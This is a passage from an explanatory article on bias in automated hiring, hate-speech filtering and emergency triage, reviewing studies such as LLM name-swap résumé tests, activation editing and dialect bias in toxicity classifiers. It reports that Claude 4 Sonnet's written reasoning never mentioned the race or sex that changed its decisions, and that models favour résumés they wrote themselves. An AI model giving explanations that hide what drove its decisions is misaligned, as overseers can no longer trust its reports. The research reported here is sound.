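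The first column's figures for the two models are estimates, because the company never used either model. For applicants whom the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from similar applicants who were interviewed. Real outcomes are consistent with these estimates. Li and colleagues ranked the people the company had interviewed by each model's score and by how much recruiters would typically favour them. The company hired 17 percent of those whom only the standard model put in the top half, compared with 7 percent of those whom only the recruiters' ranking put there.

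A third check covered borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5 percent of those with high scores from either model and about 6 percent of those with low scores, a difference that could be due to chance. It seems safe to conclude that the models chose better than the recruiters, but less safe to conclude that they were three times as good.

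The exploring model's results suggest that weakness was not the reason the standard model passed over Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model's hiring rate was 5 points lower than the standard model's 32 percent. Even if Black and Hispanic applicants accounted for that whole difference, the company would still have hired about 11 percent of those the exploring model selected for interviews, slightly more than the recruiters' overall rate. If their results had been disappointing, their share of the model's choices should also have declined over the 16 months, but it did not. However, the model could learn only from people the company had interviewed, which slowed any such correction.

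Li and colleagues also tried Amazon's remedy of removing information. When they hid race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' level. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Most applicants were Asian, so the original model had classed them as familiar. Once their race was hidden, their varied education and careers made them appear unusual, and the model gave them larger exploration bonuses.

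A quota worked less well. When the standard model had to choose each group in proportion to its share of applicants, the hiring rate fell to about 10 percent, no better than the recruiters'. The quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to choose weaker applicants from a group when few strong ones had applied and reject strong ones when many had.

None of these models could correct the interviewers' prejudice, because they were still trained to predict whether the company would hire an applicant. Job performance ratings would have been a better target, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the original training period had them.

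### When the bias shrinks, stays or grows

Cowgill's theory makes it possible to calculate how inconsistent recruiters have to be. Suppose they repeatedly choose between two applicants, of whom one is better and passes the interview with probability p₁. The other passes with the lower probability p₀. Because of prejudice, the recruiters pick the better one in only a fraction q of cases, which is at most half. If the model counts everyone without an interview as a failure, it learns these scores:

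- better applicant: q × p₁
- weaker applicant: (1 − q) × p₀

The model always picks the applicant with the higher score, so it picks the better applicant only if q is greater than p₀ / (p₀ + p₁). If the pass rates are p₀ = 30 percent and p₁ = 60 percent, the threshold is one third.

| How often recruiters pick the better applicant | Score of the better applicant | Score of the weaker applicant | How often the model picks the better applicant | Effect on the bias |
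|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | Never | Stays |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.24 | Never | Grows |
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | Always | Shrinks |

In the middle row, the model turns a tendency into a rule, like the car that learned to roll through every stop sign. The better applicants used to get one interview in five, and now they get none. If the model only copied the recruiters' choices, the recruiters would have to be right more than half the time. Here a third is enough, because the better applicants pass more of the interviews they get. This threshold falls as the difference in quality grows. If the weaker applicants passed only 10 percent of their interviews, it would be one in seven.

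Some bias remains even in the last row. The better applicant is twice as likely to pass, but her score is only a third higher, so she could still lose to someone whom the recruiters had always favoured. Cowgill concludes that this kind of training removes the bias completely only if the recruiters had chosen at random. He also suggests that experts' decisions may make worse training data than those of less experienced people, because experts are more consistent and make fewer accidental exceptions.

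Training only on interviews removes the threshold. The model can then learn the true pass rates of 60 and 30 percent if there are enough exceptions to measure them and the recruiters did not pick only the best people as exceptions. If the recruiters made no exceptions, the model has nothing to learn from.

Neither method helps if the interviewers are biased enough. If they wrongly fail half of the better applicants who deserve to pass, the better group's recorded pass rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, and the two groups look equally good in the data. If they wrongly fail more than half, the model will rank the weaker applicants higher, however inconsistent the recruiters were.

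A model that starts out less biased than the recruiters can also stop improving. Recruiters sometimes interview applicants they would usually reject, but a model scores identical applications identically, so these accidental exceptions end once it replaces them. If the employer uses the model's choices to retrain it, the model gets no new evidence about the people it rejects. To get that evidence, the employer has to keep interviewing some applicants whom the model ranks low. Some of those interviews won't lead to a hire, but at the company Li and colleagues studied, nine out of ten interviews arranged by recruiters didn't either.

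## General-purpose language models that rank job applicants

Amazon's tool and the model in Cowgill's experiment each learned from one company's hiring records. An employer can now screen applicants without such records by giving a large language model a job posting and a résumé and asking whether to interview the applicant. The language model learned from general text, such as books and websites, and then from people's ratings of its answers. If it treats applicants unfairly, no single set of past decisions caused the problem, and the employer cannot fix it by correcting its own records.

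The reason given for using these systems has hardly changed. In *Do AI Interviews Actually Work?*, the recruiting vendor FactoryFix promotes automated interviews by arguing that AI "doesn't get tired, have bad days, or forget to ask critical questions" and makes hiring fairer. Researchers have tested the fairness of language models mostly by changing the names on otherwise identical résumés, as others had done with human recruiters.

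### Early models that favoured white names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The test had three steps:

1. Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and added names typical of Black or white men or women to the résumés.
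2. They used each model to convert the texts into numbers and calculated how closely every résumé matched every job description.
3. They selected the closest 10 percent for each description and checked whether any group appeared significantly more often than the others.

Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for sex. The models favored white names in 85.1 percent of the race tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. They favored men's names in 51.9 percent of the sex tests and women's in 11.1 percent. They favored white men's names over Black men's in every test.

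These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how large the gaps were. The result for race also depended on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the American population. When they used equally common names, Black names came out ahead in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent.

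The researchers attributed the bias to society at large because nobody had tuned the models on hiring data, according to Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025). The second set of names suggests that part of the bias arose because the models favoured names they had seen more often. That would still put many Black applicants at a disadvantage, because distinctively Black names are rarer.

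### Newer models that lean the other way

Chat models have since shown the opposite bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design Kline and colleagues had used on large American employers. They tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs. For each posting, they made four pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to give each applicant a phone interview.

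| Model | Released | Gap between white and Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues found among employers. Gao and colleagues use a lower human figure of 1.6 points, which adjusts for the employer and the type of job. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

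The average gap understates how often a name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15 percent, although only their names differed. Its 3.01-point gap implies that it chose the Black applicant in about 2,183 of these pairs and the white applicant in about 1,460, so most of these decisions cancel out in the average. Employers are supposed to get consistency from software, but this model reliably gives the same answer only when the name stays the same.

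Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training pushed the models past neutral and that newer methods are bringing them back toward it. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

### Larger gaps in more realistic tests

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first tested models with simple prompts that contained one of four instructions against discrimination, and found almost no bias. They found larger gaps when they made the test more like real hiring by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.

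With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, which anyone can download, grew from 2 to 11 points. Whenever added context produced a bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

The gap also depended on prompt details that an employer might consider harmless. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

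Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the bias was about as large after they deleted it. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate, which may have made the models overcompensate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' prompt had no such instruction and most of the later models were still biased in the same direction.

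Reading a model's explanations would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Testing for more than the old prejudice

GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names looks like an inherited flaw, since the employers had the same preference. The reversed gaps look more like an overcorrection, in which training seems to have replaced the human bias with its opposite.

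An employer that checks only whether its software disadvantages Black applicants or women would approve an overcorrected model. But as Wilson and Caliskan note, American law forbids hiring decisions based on race or sex, whichever group benefits. The reversed gap can also be larger than the average gap among human employers. In the test with Meta's description it was 6 to 9 points, about three to four times as large, although the comparison is rough because the résumés and jobs were different.

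The test should also use the same prompt as the real screening, including any text about the company. GPT-5.4-mini did well in a simple test, but the models in the other study also did well until Karvonen and Marks added company descriptions. Even their more realistic prompts typically left out the detailed job description that a real screener would normally have.

### Removing race and sex inside the model

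Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing how the model processes a résumé. Inside a language model, text becomes long lists of numbers called activations. The method works like this:

1. Run the model on short invented texts about people whose race is stated or implied, and average the activations separately for Black and white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the result is a direction *u* along which the model's activations differ by race.
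3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations *v* to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the position of the activations along the direction u, which has length 1. Suppose the average position is 3 for Black applicants and −1 for white applicants. The midpoint is 1, so the formula sets every applicant's position to 1 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for sex and applied both corrections throughout the model.

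In four downloadable models, this usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names but still hinted at race by mentioning an alumni group at a historically Black college. It lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet generally can't edit its activations, so the developer would have to do it. The experiment also covered only two racial groups and two sexes. Age, disability and other characteristics would need their own directions, which someone would have to think to look for.

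### Favouring their own writing, and other new flaws

Language models make some errors that have no clear counterpart in recruiters' prejudice. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had several language models write their own versions, and then used the same models to judge the résumés. Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism, the major models scored between 67 and 82 percent.

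Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Models favoured their own writing less consistently when the competing résumé came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of two other models, while GPT-4o showed no steady preference.

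This flaw cannot come from an employer's past decisions, because the original résumés predate the technology. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17 to 63 percent. Much of the preference remained, and a check for bias by race or sex would not detect it.

Another new flaw is sensitivity to the order of applicants. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. They found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model had to choose between two applicants, their order significantly affected which one it picked. An employer can catch this by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

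The models also generally distinguished stronger from weaker qualifications better when they gave numerical scores than when they answered pass or fail. Name tests like the one by Gao and colleagues use yes-or-no answers, so they may test a model in the format where it is worst at telling qualifications apart.

Adding a name to a résumé can change how a model scores it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names, and found that some models scored the named versions lower and others scored them higher. Gemini-fast gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white. A test that only compares these groups with each other could miss this effect.

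### AI interviewers with human decision-makers

None of these name tests measures whether a model helps employers find good workers. The best evidence of a benefit comes from a different task, interviewing applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent built on a language model, or a choice between the two. The experiment included 67,056 applications, and the main comparison between people and AI covers 53,660 of them, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment.

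The AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters reviewed every interview, looked at the applicant's results on a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received offers, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person, a difference of about ten offers per 1,000 applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

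Some of the extra hires may have come from recruiters being more generous when they reviewed interviews they hadn't conducted, since in the human group they reviewed only their own. If generosity explained all of the extra hires, however, those hires should have been weaker and left sooner. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 percent more likely to be employed after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new employees were no less productive.

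They attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. Human interviewers vary in what they ask, which adds noise to the information the decision-maker receives. The AI's interviews were more structured and covered more of the required topics, though the difference was modest on one measure. In the 2025 version, 42 percent of the AI's interviews counted as comprehensive, compared with 39 percent of the human ones. Kahneman expected machines to remove this kind of human inconsistency, and here the employer kept people for the final judgment.

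The evidence on fairness is weaker. In a survey, 3.30 percent of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 percent in the human group. FactoryFix bases its claim of a fairer process on this result. The survey measured how applicants felt they were treated, but it does not show that recruiters judged men and women more equally afterwards.

Five percent of applicants ended the interview with the AI because they did not want to talk to a machine, and the AI had technical difficulties in 7 percent of cases. Even so, 78 percent of applicants who were given a choice picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person, so an employer that offers a choice can't assume the two groups are alike when comparing them.

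Random assignment makes this a strong study, but it covers one company, one labour market and one type of job. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California may settle whether a company that sells screening software is liable when the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he alleges that the company's tools relied on biased training data and rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Some of the rejections reached him outside business hours, within an hour of his application.

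Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. That July she rejected his claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday is an employment agency. She allowed his claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to Workday, which would make Workday their agent.

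In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

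The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the three disputed features came from two companies, learned from different data, and work only if an employer switches them on.

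Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected by many employers of all kinds. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants fail at employers with and without the features. But the data Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

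## Hate-speech filters trained on human moderation labels

Social media companies pay people, often through contractors, to decide which posts break their rules. Filters that automate this work usually learn from posts that people labelled as hateful or acceptable. Nothing that happens later proves a moderator wrong about a hateful post, the way a bad hire may eventually prove a recruiter wrong, so engineers usually have to test a filter against more human labels.

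### Why platforms want fewer human moderators

Human moderation is usually criticised for being slow and inconsistent, and for harming the people who do it. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes Charles Arthur as saying that moderators are traumatised by what they see, but that people complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI takes over.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years. AI would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and help the company apply human judgment "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". In early tests, the AI caught twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

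The announcement gives no such figures for hate speech, where people disagree more than they do about scams. Cost is another motive. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests by June, and the change could save billions of dollars a year.

### How filters learned to penalise a dialect

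The clearest evidence that such filters inherit human flaws dates from 2019 and concerns much simpler models. Some everyday words in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, sound rude to outsiders. Alphabet's Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring the toxicity of text, gave "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

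That example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which studied two collections of tweets labelled by online workers. The first had about 25,000 tweets, marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the second had about 100,000, marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Software estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

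Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. They compared African American English with "white-aligned" English, which uses vocabulary typical of white users.

| Classifier's error, judged by the workers' labels | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
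| Second collection: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: hateful, abusive or spam, but passed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too harsh on tweets in African American English and, as the last row shows, too lenient on white-aligned ones. An overall accuracy score would have hidden this. The first classifier matched the workers' labels on 94.3 percent of tweets in African American English but only 87.5 percent of white-aligned tweets. It got 46.3 percent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English wrong but only 5.7 percent of all tweets in that dialect, so the workers must have labeled at least 88 percent of the dialect's tweets offensive. A model that calls nearly all of them offensive will therefore match most of the labels.

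*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explains part of this imbalance. Davidson and Weber had helped build the first collection by searching Twitter for terms from a dictionary of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search brought in too many tweets in that dialect.

The three researchers trained classifiers on five collections, including both of those above, and ran them on other tweets. The classifier trained on the first collection labeled 17.3 percent of tweets in black-aligned language as offensive, compared with 6.5 percent in white-aligned language. The disparity persisted in a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists, which flagged 2.3 percent of black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2 percent of white-aligned ones.

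Nobody had checked those other tweets for abuse, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that contained the same word. The gaps usually shrank but persisted, and a few reversed. For example, among tweets with one reclaimed slur (an insult that the targeted group now uses for itself, often with affection), the classifier trained on the first collection flagged 57.8 percent of black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 64.5 percent of white-aligned ones.

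Both studies show that classifiers learn a pattern in workers' labels. Neither tested professional moderators on the same tweets, so they don't show whether switching to such a filter would have made a platform treat Black users worse.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators, the people who write the labels, would label tweets differently if they had more information. They collected new labels for 1,351 tweets, with five annotators per tweet in each of three groups. The table shows how often annotators answered yes for tweets in African American English.

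| What annotators knew | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the declines except the one from 26.9 to 23.2 percent are too large to be due to chance. So annotators probably chose some of the original labels because they lacked context, which a company could give them at little cost.

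However, labeling fewer tweets offensive does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also reinforce annotators' hidden biases. It describes methods that correct the model instead. One method, which measures how strongly each two-word phrase is associated with each label, reduced the bias against Black-oriented tweets in models trained on two datasets.

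### What annotators believe

Missing context is one problem, and annotators' own opinions are another. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs, including one that measured racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists.

Annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. The link was far weaker for harmless posts in African American English. Racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with rating those posts as racist, or less than 1 percent of the variation, and no significant link with rating them as offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts that could also contain swearing and slurs, and conservative annotators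 rated posts in the dialect as both more offensive and more racist.

Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore do little to reduce dialect bias. Sap and colleagues suggest choosing annotators who speak the dialect or understand that its typical words are not toxic in themselves.

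Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective API's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they call this part a pilot study. If the difference is confirmed, the tool underrates racism in much the same way as some of the people whose posts it is supposed to moderate.

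### Asking about facts instead of rules

A filter can also be harsher than human judges because its annotators answered the wrong question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented policies for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on an online forum. The forum policy banned any comment that did at least one of three things:

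1. It made negative remarks about race, sexual orientation, gender, religion or another sensitive characteristic.
2. It threatened a person, group or organisation.
3. It used obscene language.

One group of annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the policy, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. A second group read the policy and judged whether the comment broke it. For each policy, 20 people in each group labelled each of 2,000 items.

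In all four settings, the group that judged only the facts produced more violations, although the two procedures should give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

A hypothetical forum comment contains one mild swear word. Of the 20 people asked about its features, 11 say that it contains obscene language. Of the 20 who read the policy, 9 say that it breaks the rule. This 10-point gap is about the average absolute difference for forum comments. A filter that follows the majority would learn to delete the comment if trained on the first group's labels and to keep it if trained on the second group's.

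Counting any yes as a violation can widen the gap. If 10 percent of people say yes to each of the three questions, and their answers are independent, then 27 percent (1 − 0.9³) say yes at least once and so record a violation. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people who knew the policy were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features in the study.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could hurt someone, because a wrong verdict may punish an innocent person while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. They did not test this directly, but they did rule out ignorance of the question's purpose as the cause. The difference remained when they told the first group what the question was for, such as deciding whether a comment was respectful.

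Balagopalan and colleagues tested the models against the verdicts of people who knew the policy. In every setting, models trained on factual labels wrongly reported more violations than models trained on labels based on the rule. On forum comments, labels based on the rule improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while a larger model improved it by only 2.1 percent. The effect may be smaller in moderation than the study's overall results suggest, because results for comments varied a lot between training runs and only 3.5 percent of individual comments received significantly different labels from the two groups of labelers, compared with 37.8 percent of meals.

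The filter has a new flaw: it deletes some comments that a moderator who knows the rule would have let stand, because its annotators were never asked about the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that using factual labels is standard practice, and they name Perspective API as an example, but companies disclose too little to prove it. Training on moderators' actual verdicts, as Meta reportedly did, should avoid this flaw, but it passes on whatever prejudices the moderators had.

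### Language models that read the policy

Platforms can now give a language model their written policy along with a post and ask whether the post breaks it. That is the question the platform wants answered, and the model needs no moderation labels to answer it. But the model's earlier training, including preference training, still influences which posts it treats as hateful.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how moderation systems handle reclaimed slurs. Systems built for moderation did not clearly differ from general ones. Users could steer only the systems that take their policy from the prompt. Even in those systems, explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A platform that rewrites its policy to protect reclaimed slurs may therefore change how the system justifies deletions without changing which posts it deletes.

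Another audit, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), compared how models label the same sentence when it refers to different groups. On these matched sentences, most of the gaps in wrongful flagging between groups disappeared. Those gaps had come from reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. That looks like progress from an early version of Perspective API, which gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man", according to research that Davidson and colleagues cite. But people who use their own group's reclaimed slurs still risk being wrongly flagged.

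Dialect bias also persists. Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular classifier of the older type, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard English on average. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times higher. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that four newer language models changed some of their hate-speech classifications when researchers added signs of the speaker's ethnicity, including dialect. Some sensitivity to who is speaking is desirable because the same word can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another, so the number of changed classifications does not show how many were mistakes.

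Models' agreement with human labels can be poor. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested four fairly small models on three collections of posts, giving each model 16 personalities to adopt. On one collection, Ministral-8B often disagreed with the human labels on at least 70 percent of posts, while another model usually disagreed on 30 to 50 percent. On the collection that Davidson and Weber helped to build, almost all the models frequently disagreed with the labels on more than 70 percent of posts. Those labels come from online workers and have the dialect bias described above, so the models may have been right in some of these cases. A comparison with trained policy experts would be more informative, but Meta's published figures do not include one for hate speech.

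*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that accuracy on hate speech was around five points higher when the prompt used a version of the policy written for human annotators.

Even if each language model is consistent with itself, different models often disagree markedly about the same content, according to research cited in *xList-Hate* (2026). A platform that replaces one model with another may in effect change its rules for every user at once, without changing its written policy. Meta has already replaced Google's Gemini with its own model, and says its Community Standards are staying the same.

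### Which standard should a filter meet?

Calling a filter biased, or claiming to have removed its bias, requires a standard for which posts are hateful. Even well-informed, careful people disagree about that standard. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a slur that many Black Americans use innocently among themselves. They accept that a filter should not penalise this use, but ask what it should do when a white user says the word to a Black user, and whether the answer depends on how well the two know each other.

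One proposal is to train annotators to apply the platform's written policy, regardless of what they personally find offensive. Balagopalan and colleagues discuss a version by Paul Röttger and co-authors, who distinguish it from deliberately collecting annotators' varied opinions. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses such a standard. It starts from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022 and judges tweets by Twitter's hateful conduct policy at the time. Everyone can read a written policy, and users can cite it to contest a decision. But the platform alone writes the policy, and terms such as "dehumanising" leave plenty of room for annotators' own beliefs.

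Balagopalan and colleagues would still ask people about the rule, but companies would collect new judgments from a representative group instead of reusing old decisions. The process would be designed to limit bias and would cost more. The researchers also want developers to publish the exact question that annotators answered, at almost no cost.

In their 2021 paper, Sap and colleagues instead ask whose perspective should count, and urge developers to consider everyone a filter affects. One option they mention is a digital jury, in which a platform chooses whose judgments decide a case. That choice can change the outcome. Suppose 20 of 100 users speak a dialect, and 2 of those 20 and 50 of the other 80 think a post is hateful. A vote of all users goes 52 to 48 for deleting it. If a jury gives dialect speakers half the weight, the same opinions produce only about 36 percent support for deletion,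 the average of 10 percent and 62.5 percent, and the post stays up.

Sap and colleagues also suggest training models to predict how different people would rate a post, instead of predicting a single majority label. A moderator could then see, for example, that most users object to a post while most speakers of its dialect do not, but the platform would still have to decide what to do with the post.

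Meta's claim that its systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans is hard to interpret without a stated standard for what counts as a mistake. If the people who checked the decisions shared the moderators' view of African American English, they would mark both the moderator and the AI correct for deleting the same harmless post.

Appeals could reveal some of these errors, because users can explain context that a filter missed. But appeals mostly concern posts that a platform has removed, and only those whose writers object. According to Harrison Dupré, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. If fewer appeals succeed, Meta will also have fewer corrected decisions to retrain its models with.

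## Emergency triage: learning from nurses' urgency scores

In triage, nurses sort patients by urgency as they arrive at an emergency department, so that the sickest see a doctor first. Unlike a moderator's verdict on a hateful post, a triage nurse's decision can turn out to be wrong within the hour, so engineers can train a model on what happened to the patients instead of on the nurses' scores.

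The usual reason for automating triage is that nurses are inconsistent. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, a French study, attributes the variation in their scores to differences in experience, time pressure and fatigue. It describes AI as able to work continuously and decide consistently.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Over 70 percent of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. In outline, the nurse decides as follows:

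1. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention immediately gets level 1.
2. A patient at high risk, who should not wait, gets level 2.
3. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids. Two or more types mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.

Vital signs such as heart rate help, but much depends on the nurse's judgment.

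### How often nurses get it wrong

The largest study of these scores, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses listed the treatments and events that indicate critical illness, then wrote rules for comparing each score with what the patient turned out to need.

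| Nurse's score | Not urgent enough if the patient then | Too urgent if the patient then |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | (cannot happen) | used fewer than two types of resource and had no critical treatment |
| Level 2 | needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival | used fewer than two types of resource |
| Level 3 | needed a lifesaving intervention at any time, or another critical treatment | used fewer than two types of resource |
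| Level 4 | used two or more types of resource, had any listed treatment or entered hospital | used no resources |
| Level 5 | used any resource, had any listed treatment or entered hospital | (cannot happen) |

By these rules, nurses rated urgency too low (under-triage) in 3.3 percent of visits and too high (over-triage) in 28.9 percent. The under-triage rate is low only because few patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed a critical treatment, nurses put 66 percent in level 1 or 2 and the rest in levels 3 to 5. Those in the lower-urgency levels included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

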